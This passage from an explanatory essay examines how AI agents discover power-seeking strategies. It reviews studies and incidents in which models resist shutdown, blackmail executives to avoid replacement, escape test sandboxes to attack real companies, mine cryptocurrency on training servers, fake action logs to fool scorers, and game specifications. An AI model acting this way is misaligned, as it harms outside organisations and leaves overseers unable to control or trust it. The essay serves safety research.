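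Locking up the ramps is a way of controlling resources purely to serve another goal. It isn't power-seeking in the full sense, because the game provided the ramps for both teams to use. Agents can need a lot of play to discover such a strategy without an example. The seekers learned to ride boxes after about 90 billion steps of play, at 240 steps a game. The trained agents could then repeat the trick without search, because it had become part of their learned action probabilities.

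### Recall from human text

A language model can learn many power-seeking strategies from its training text instead of discovering them by trial and error. That text includes histories of coups, accounts of computer break-ins, manuals for renting cloud machines, and decades of argument about what a dangerous AI would do.

A model trained mainly to predict text can do surprisingly well even at tasks where careful planning matters. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old language model trained this way, solved 66.5 percent of the chess puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, without searching.

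Suppose the coding agent has learned from its training text to assign a probability of 0.5 to looking for another machine when the tests are slow, and 0.9 to each of the next two steps. By the formula for Levin tree search, it will find the plan after examining at most seven partial plans. Learned heuristics reduce the search less for the thousand-step plan, because books don't contain a particular company's passwords or its administrators' habits.

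A model's training text can also affect its choices. If most of the AI systems in that text lie and resist shutdown, a model acting as an AI assistant might predict that the assistant will do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent machines. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

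The models then answered 4,174 questions that each offered an acceptable action and a harmful one. The harmful action always had some instrumental appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had produced no matching documents for 1,503 of the questions.

| Training text about AI | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
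| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. After the models were trained further as chat assistants and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples still chose the harmful action in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the one that had read ordinary text. The model with bad examples ended up somewhat better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away if a model has seen plenty of it.

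Every question listed both actions, so the experiment measured which one a model chose, not whether it could have found them itself. Training can make a model more likely to find a power-seeking strategy but less inclined to use it, because many of the documents about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers the harmful option and decides against it. The models were also small and only had to pick an answer, so the percentages don't predict how often a current agent would misbehave on real tasks.

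Anthropic found a similar effect in a much stronger model. In 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model's safety training had covered mostly chat, so in this unfamiliar setting it acted the way its original training text had led it to expect an AI to act. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

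Euronews (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The experiment doesn't establish that, because good stories could reduce blackmail even if such text didn't cause it. Silicon Canals, a news site that had reported the explanation as fact, published a correction in October 2026 calling it the researchers' preferred hypothesis. The site also noted that later models may have been trained on text about the test, which makes their good results harder to interpret.

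A model may pick up a tendency even from text that contains no examples of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The documents never demonstrated reward hacking, but training on them could make the models do it more or less often. A forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, concludes that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make the harm more likely. Keeping the descriptions private would also keep them from people who work on defenses. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones.

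Training on documents can't correct everything that a model learns later. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether this could be prevented by training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent a similar effect with their documents about well-behaved AI.

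### Strategies unlike anything in training

A learned heuristic works best in situations like those it was learned from. In the Sokoban experiment, the network had learned only from the easier levels, which it could solve without search. Two of the 1,000 test levels took more than half of the total search.

One of the Minecraft agents got stuck for the same reason. It learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt iron, although the videos it had learned from showed people smelting it. The researchers think the network gave smelting too low a probability for the agent ever to try it and get the reward.

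Searchers can guard against such gaps by mixing a little randomness into the learned probabilities. If the coding agent follows its network 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among its 10 actions, every action has a probability of at least 0.001. Suppose a six-step plan includes one step that the network would never suggest, and each of the other steps has a probability of about 0.9. The search then examines up to about 10,000 partial plans before finding it. With two such unsuggested steps, the limit is 9 million, more than a blind search needs. Orseau and colleagues also describe a mixture that in effect gives half of the effort to blind search, so a misleading network can at most double blind search's limit on the number of partial plans examined.

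Neither method makes it practical to find a long plan with many steps that the network would never suggest. Each such step multiplies the limit by about a thousand, so 20 of them in a thousand-step plan multiply it by 10^60. Lasting control over many systems would probably involve at least 20, since the defenders would respond in ways that no text describes. Strategies that use leftover passwords or rented machines are easier to find, because programmers have written about them for decades and an agent that has read this work starts with much of the search already done.

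## What have AI agents found in practice, and how much planning did it take?

In 2025 and 2026, several developers reported that their AI agents had taken computing capacity, passwords or network access that nobody had assigned to them. Some agents found the opportunity by themselves during training or testing. In other cases, researchers wrote it into a scenario to see whether the agent would take it.

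| Case | Task | What the agents gained or resisted | Source of the opportunity | Steps | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2025 | Coding and similar work, in training | Processors for cryptocurrency mining, a hidden outside connection | The agent found it | Probably a few commands | On and off, across several runs |
| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | Break into a program through one specified flaw | Internet access, passwords, control of parts of another company's systems | The agents found it | About 17,600 actions, most of which failed | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents |
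| Anthropic's test agents, 2026 | Find hidden data on a simulated network | Access to three organizations' real systems | The agents found it, through a connection left open by mistake | From a few attempts to thousands | 6 of 141,006 runs |
| Blackmail scenario, 2025 | Handle a company's email | Resisted replacement | Researchers planted it | One email | Up to 96 percent, depending on the model |
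| Shutdown tests, 2025 | Solve simple math problems | Resisted shutdown | Researchers planted it | One or two commands | 0 to 97 percent, depending on the model and instructions |

Except for the 17,600 actions, the step counts are rough estimates.

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, a coding agent built by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the paper, a firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring, and their timestamps matched training episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted processors from training to mining. In one case, it had also opened a connection through which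 an outside computer could reach the system.

The task prompts didn't ask for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the team then tightened the agent's restrictions.

ROME clearly found these actions without help, but whether it planned them is much less clear. *Let It Flow* calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. That phrase combines two different explanations, because an agent takes an instrumental action as a means to something else, while a side effect needn't serve any purpose.

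If ROME had been planning, we might expect it to mention a use for the money in its reasoning, or to spend the money later. The team's account of the incident describes neither. Mining also took processors away from other work, so it's hard to see how mining would have helped with a coding task.

Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* gives the other explanation, that reinforcement learning encouraged the agent to explore. An agent that explores will sometimes take an irrelevant action in a successful episode. Training may then make that action more likely along with the useful ones, so the agent can develop a habit without having a reason for it.

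Purely random exploration can't fully explain the mining, though. Setting up mining takes several correct commands in a row, and an agent that chose commands at random would almost never produce them. A language model's training text probably includes many guides to mining and many reports of intruders mining on hijacked machines. The most likely explanation is therefore that ROME recalled a familiar routine while exploring, and that training may have reinforced it. ROME trained on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, so a routine it started only once in 100,000 attempts would have appeared about ten times.

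It would help to know whether the mining became more common during training and whether episodes with mining earned higher rewards. Without that information, the ROME case is good evidence that an agent can find such actions with little planning, but weak evidence that this agent was seeking resources for a purpose.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym. This test requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents without some of the usual safeguards to measure everything they could do. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other.

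On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in to its systems. It attributed the attack to autonomous agents but couldn't tell which model they ran on (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to a technical report OpenAI later published, its test agents had reached the internet through a service meant only to supply them with software packages. They then used passwords that people had accidentally made public, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain administrator-level access to some of those systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

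Nobody had suggested any of the following steps to the agents. In May, an agent was given a training task that depended on web links it couldn't open. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to reach the internet through the package service. It failed, but left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed realized it could leave a note on the same service, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, agents had used what they learned there to get internet access.

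These agents worked backward from an obstacle, much like the coding agent whose tests were too slow for its deadline. They lacked a file, they needed access to get it, and other agents might have had that access.

Obstacles also explain much of what happened in July, since agents whose ordinary plan worked had little reason to keep searching. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

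#### How many agents found it, and how many joined

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) makes it possible to distinguish finding a strategy from choosing to use it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

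If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, then at most 6 percent used the board and at most 3.5 percent joined the attack. Most agents therefore never faced the choice of whether to join. But of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

We can't conclude that 90 percent of all the agents would have joined if they had known about it. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board, where they received requests and assignments from other agents. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate, which may have made them more willing to help.

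The board made discovery much easier for latecomers, who only had to read a message to learn what another agent had found. The agent that started the main board posted its first request for help seven hours after noticing that it could write to the package service. Three hours after that post, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. The attack spread in the same way. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another repeated it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

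OpenAI replaced the package service in early July, after the agents' activity had made it crash, and this erased the messages on the earlier board. Within days, agents found a new way to leave notes. Their model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks that training had probably made the idea of leaving notes more obvious to them.

Training had rewarded similar behavior in other tasks. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. So by July, the agents had learned to look for workarounds like this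 whenever their ordinary tools failed.

#### How much planning it took

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The count includes the agents' dead ends, so it doesn't measure the length of a plan. The successful route had about six stages: leaving the test machine, reaching the internet, finding passwords, reading files on Hugging Face's servers, running commands there and gaining administrator rights.

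No agent had to work out this route in advance. Hundreds of agents were involved, and they could tell immediately whether a step had worked, as when trying a password. Each successful stage also made the next one easier. After running their first commands on a Hugging Face server, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

The agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and 66 in shared infrastructure or passwords more broadly. Many hoped to find something useful without knowing what it would be. This behavior resembles that of a planner with learned value estimates, which can seek resources before it has any plan for using them.

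The attack was also unnecessary. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that let them calculate the correct flag for any task in the test. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI wasn't running it, so they could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. Their mistaken belief about what counted as success had the same effect as a stricter standard, because they kept searching after they had found a plan that would have worked.

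The agents didn't always act to protect their own futures. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agent agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of success, reasoning that this chance was already close to zero. Others tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found at least 96 records with faked entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to do this, they wrote about tricking the automated scorer, not about hiding from people.

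METR's counts may contain errors. Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Those agents made mistakes, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack.

### Anthropic's agents and a connection left open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own hacking tests for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's model Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Claude's task was to break into a simulated network and find a hidden flag. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, so it didn't need to break out of the test environment.

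Four of the six runs involved the same task, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

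Claude Mythos 5 provided the clearest example of means-ends analysis. It decided to publish a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company's computers to download it. Publishing required an account, the account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. Claude couldn't find a free phone number, so it tried several ways to get money for one. When these failed, it went back a step and found an email provider that let it sign up. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and Claude used passwords from that company to get further into its systems.

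The chain resembles Newell and Simon's example of the parent who phones a repair shop in order to take a child to nursery school. Claude did not need money at the start of the task. Money became useful four obstacles later, and Claude got there by considering only a few options at each point. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it happened without Claude aiming to become rich or searching every possible sequence of actions.

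In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This isn't the chance that Claude will take an opening when it has one, because most of the runs may have contained no comparable opening. Four of the six runs also came from a single unlucky choice of name. The rate can't be compared directly with the rate for OpenAI's agents, which pooled their discoveries and in many cases worked for days.

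Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. It had told Claude to attack a network, and for most of each run Claude believed that the systems it reached were simulated. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether Claude would choose to seize real systems, but better evidence of how easily an agent that searches widely can find an opening its developers have missed.

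Other testers have seen higher rates. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). One agent faked identities to plant malicious software. OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the same day as the UK study, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

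### Tests that supply the opportunity

In the best-known experiments on power-seeking, the agent has very little to find for itself. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), a study published by Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

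The researchers didn't suggest blackmail, so the models had to connect two facts themselves. But the facts appeared close together in a short set of messages, and using them took a single email. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that this arrangement may have made blackmail unusually obvious. They had also deliberately closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. Because the planted opportunity removed most of the searching, the 96 percent mainly measures how often the model chose blackmail once it was easy to find.

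Suppose an agent doing ordinary office work came across such a combination of facts in one task out of 10,000. If it then chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, it would blackmail someone about once in 10,400 tasks. One office would rarely see this, but a company whose agents complete millions of tasks a day would see it often.

Later work shows that whether models choose blackmail depends heavily on their alternatives. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, ran the blackmail scenario with ten models and gave them a way to report concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from 39 percent to about 1 percent, even though the opportunity for blackmail was as easy to find as before. Anthropic's later training on stories and documents also reduced blackmail without hiding the opportunity.

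The shutdown tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, are simpler still. A model solved a series of easy math problems. Partway through, it received a warning that the computer would run a shutdown script the next time it asked for a problem. The model could read and change that script. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled it even when their instructions told them not to interfere. In some versions of the test, the rate reached 97 percent.

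In this test, the warning identified the obstacle, and removing the obstacle took one or two commands. Even a planner with very little compute could find that plan, so limited compute can't explain a low rate of resistance.

A high rate of shutdown resistance also doesn't necessarily mean that a model wants to keep running. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The model seemed to treat finishing the math problems as its top priority. When they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini when given the same instruction. This suggests that the models resisted because shutdown was an obstacle to their task. A planner that reasons this way can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival, but a clear instruction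 can change its choice.

### When agents find an option and leave it

More capable models don't always take forbidden opportunities more often, which suggests that discovery isn't the only limit. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives results from a test environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, its more capable successor, did so in 3.1 percent. Since the newer model is unlikely to have become so much worse at noticing these opportunities, Anthropic had probably changed what it did when it noticed them.

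OpenAI's agents showed a similar difference without any change of model. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. Such instructions might keep an agent from looking for openings as well as from using them, so the result doesn't completely isolate the agent's choice of whether to use an opening. But it shows that an agent's conduct can change greatly while its underlying ability to find a plan stays the same.

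Even during the attack on Hugging Face, agents passed up some of the options they had found. One recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It didn't use the key because doing so seemed unethical, but it kept using other stolen passwords. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the attackers ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only in a mode that simulates their effects.

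Models can also find more abstract strategies on their own. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned unprompted during training about how its present actions would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

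Keeping one's goals unchanged is one of the five useful means on Bostrom's list. A language model that knows how training works can come up with the basic idea in a few sentences of reasoning. Apollo's finding is therefore evidence that an AI can find this strategy with limited planning, though having the idea is much easier than controlling what a later model learns.

Models' awareness of being tested makes all of these rates harder to interpret. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of runs when it said the situation was real, but in 6.5 percent when it said it was being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. In a separate test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment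 evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 was equally suspicious in the weakened environment and never broke the rules when it suspected a test. All of its violations would then have come from the 4 percent of scenarios where it didn't suspect one, and it would have broken the rules in about 78 percent of those. Nothing suggests that the true rate is that high, since a model can suspect a test and behave just as it otherwise would, but the overall violation rate of 3.1 percent isn't enough to rule it out.

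## Does more reasoning make power-seeking more likely?

Users of many language models can choose how much the model reasons before it acts. This setting, often called reasoning effort, changes the planning compute without changing the model, so it allows a direct test of whether a lack of compute keeps a planner from finding power-seeking strategies. If it does, the same model should use these strategies more often at high effort than at low effort.

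The increase should be largest for strategies that are moderately hard to find. Suppose the coding agent uses 100 tokens on each partial plan it examines, so it can examine 25 partial plans with 2,500 tokens and 160 with 16,000. If the agent has learned to look for another machine when tests are slow, it finds the machine-time plan within seven partial plans, and either number of tokens is enough. If it has learned to ignore other machines, it may need to examine 3,700 partial plans, and neither is likely to be enough. The extra tokens make the most difference when finding a strategy takes between 25 and 160 partial plans.

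A rate of power-seeking that stays the same at every level of reasoning effort therefore counts against the argument only in some tests. When a strategy is obvious, a model doesn't need extra compute to find it. The argument would be much weaker if models often used well-hidden strategies and did so as readily at low effort as at high effort, because search would then not have been the obstacle.

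### Asking models about being switched off

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Their tests of advanced AI risks used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as survival, power and wealth.

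To vary the length of reasoning, the team gave Claude and the open models a keyword such as "think harder" and a budget of zero to 16,384 tokens. For OpenAI's models, it used the low, medium and high reasoning settings. Models did not follow the budgets exactly, but they reasoned for longer when the budget was larger.

The clearest trends came from questions about survival. In one, the model is told that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the old one, and is asked whether it is okay with that. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72 to 76 percent, and stayed at 71 to 72 percent for DeepSeek R1.

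Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With the largest reasoning budget, it often described a "deep reluctance" about ending, though it also questioned whether this preference was real or simulated.

Gema and colleagues highlighted the survival questions because the trends there were clear. Nine models and 15 question sets make 135 combinations, so a few clear trends could appear by chance. On the questions about seeking power, reasoning length made little difference for almost all the models.

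Even a strong trend in such answers would be weak evidence about what a model would plan. The question states both options, so the model doesn't have to come up with a strategy, and it has no tools to prevent the shutdown. A model that objects to being shut down may never think of a way to prevent it.

Models' words are also a poor guide to what they do. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user give each of 15 models a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up computing power, and compared the conversation with a log of the model's actions. The models resisted or delayed the change in 26.4 percent of episodes, and their words matched their actions in only 43 percent of those. In another 35 percent, the model promised to make the change but never did.

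A model's stated judgments can differ sharply from its behavior. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 86 percent of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks.

### Reasoning effort and misbehavior in tasks

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) has the broadest comparison of reasoning effort levels. It studies reward hacking, which it calls specification gaming. It introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. Most of the settings do not involve power, but they offer a forbidden way to reach a goal.

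All six models tested at both low and high effort gamed the task more often overall at high effort. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. The increase was largest in OpenAI's models. For three of the six models, the error bars for low and high effort overlapped. Every model had at least one setting where extra effort reduced gaming. In the sales task, for example, more reasoning made the Claude models game the task less, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed it more.

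The direction of the overall trend fits the argument that finding power-seeking strategies takes compute, but the two Claude models gamed tasks at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other reasoning level. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately chose exploits that take little skill to carry out, so these models probably had little searching to do. Reasoning may instead have let them reconsider their initial approach.

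Training had a clearer effect than reasoning effort. The team compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason, and gaming rose by 32 to 170 percent. We would expect this if much of the search for strategies happens during training.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested what happens in training when an exploit is harder to find. A small model learned to solve math problems whose prompts contained a hint that gave away the answer. In the harder versions, the model had to work out the hint, which might be written as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to exploit harder hints, but in every version it ended up with nearly the full reward.

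Extra effort may also help an agent find things simply because the agent looks around more. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that as effort rises, agents can devote less of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from what they already have and more to retrieving information, checking it and recovering from errors. A coding agent that opens more files is more likely to come across a leftover password, even if it isn't looking for one.

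In other comparisons, more reasoning has little effect, or affects execution. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a test in which agents receive reports of bugs that do not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5 percent of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8 percent at the highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the reasoning effort.

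In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played the killer in a social deception game. Its win rate fell from 58 percent to 21 percent at high reasoning effort because it kept delaying attacks until nobody could see them, which gave the other players time to finish their missions. The high-effort figure comes from only 24 matches. The game also assigned the model its goal, so extra reasoning changed how it pursued that goal, not whether it had one.

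### Reasoning that helps a model follow its rules

More compute also gives a model more opportunity to identify that a rule applies. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method based on this idea. The company first trains a reasoning model to be helpful. It then gives a model a request and the relevant safety rules, records the reasoning and the answer, and deletes the rules from the record. Training on many such records teaches the model to recall the rules without being given them. Finally, a second model that has the rules scores responses, and reinforcement learning rewards the good ones.

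In OpenAI's example, a user asks in code for a payment method that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decodes the request, recalls the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that answered immediately might not have worked out what the user wanted. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 and GPT-4o are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

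*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) comes closer to isolating it. Its tests scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long text, and the model has to put them together. More reasoning effort raised the share of safe responses at every text length, although the gains shrank as effort increased. Extra reasoning helped most when the pieces were hardest to combine.

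The search-cost argument predicts the same pattern for power-seeking strategies, but here it takes compute to find a reason to refuse. The coding agent might likewise use extra tokens to find both an idle machine and the company rule against using it.

In some tests, models also show less self-preservation bias when they reason more. For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly higher on average. Each model answered twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model defended the old system when answering as that system but recommended the new one when answering as the replacement. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, this happened in 69.8 percent of scenarios at low effort, 54.8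 percent at medium and 37.9 percent at high. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 85.6 percent with reasoning off and 41.6 percent with it on.

A smaller experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave a result in the same direction. Telling o4-mini to pursue profit changed how permissive its decisions were by about 20 percentage points at low reasoning effort, but only about 3 points at high reasoning effort. The result is preliminary because each condition had ten trials.

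It's less clear why longer reasoning has these effects. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a raise. The models were generally more honest when they had longer to deliberate. But when another model read the reasoning without its conclusion, it correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest outcomes and only 53 percent of the deceptive ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

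Yuan and colleagues therefore doubt that the arguments in the text explain the whole effect. They found that rewording the question, sampling again or adding noise inside the network flipped deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Longer reasoning may act in a similar way, by giving an unstable answer more chances to change.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether reasoning improves refusals much. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of reasoning. Given one case that would end in refusal and one that would end in compliance, the classifier could tell which was which 84 to 95 percent of the time. Turning reasoning on left the usual response unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

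The models were fairly small and were answering requests rather than working as agents, so the finding may not carry over to long tasks. But it does weaken the assumption that a model that writes about its rules is using them to decide. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents under pressure can break safety rules they fully understand, so recalling a rule may not be enough to make a model follow it.

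### Do errors become more random or more systematic?

A sustained power-seeking plan needs more than one bad decision. The agent has to keep working toward the same end, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors have that kind of consistency. They gave each model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They define incoherence as

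variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose two agents each resist shutdown in 10 percent of runs. The first always resists in one situation out of ten and never in the others. Its errors are entirely systematic, so its incoherence is 0 percent. The second resists at random in 10 percent of runs in every situation. If we count resisting as 1 and complying as 0, its average is 0.1, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its incoherence is 90 percent.

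The difference matters for long plans. If a plan requires ten decisions to keep resisting, and the second agent makes each one independently, it completes the plan once in ten billion attempts. The first agent completes the plan whenever it is in the situation that triggers its resistance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. The models' errors were more scattered, or incoherent, on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty explains only part of this, because when the team compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were about as accurate but their errors were still more scattered.

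Larger budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to catch mistakes. Comparing a model's longer attempts with its shorter ones gave a different result, perhaps because a model rambles when it's stuck. Only the comparison between budgets shows what happens when a developer changes planning compute.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make a thousand-step seizure of control less likely, but it would do little to prevent a three-step one, which an agent can complete while only briefly pursuing a bad goal. Decisions within a run also affect one another, because an agent can read its earlier reasoning and continue from there. OpenAI's test agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for days.

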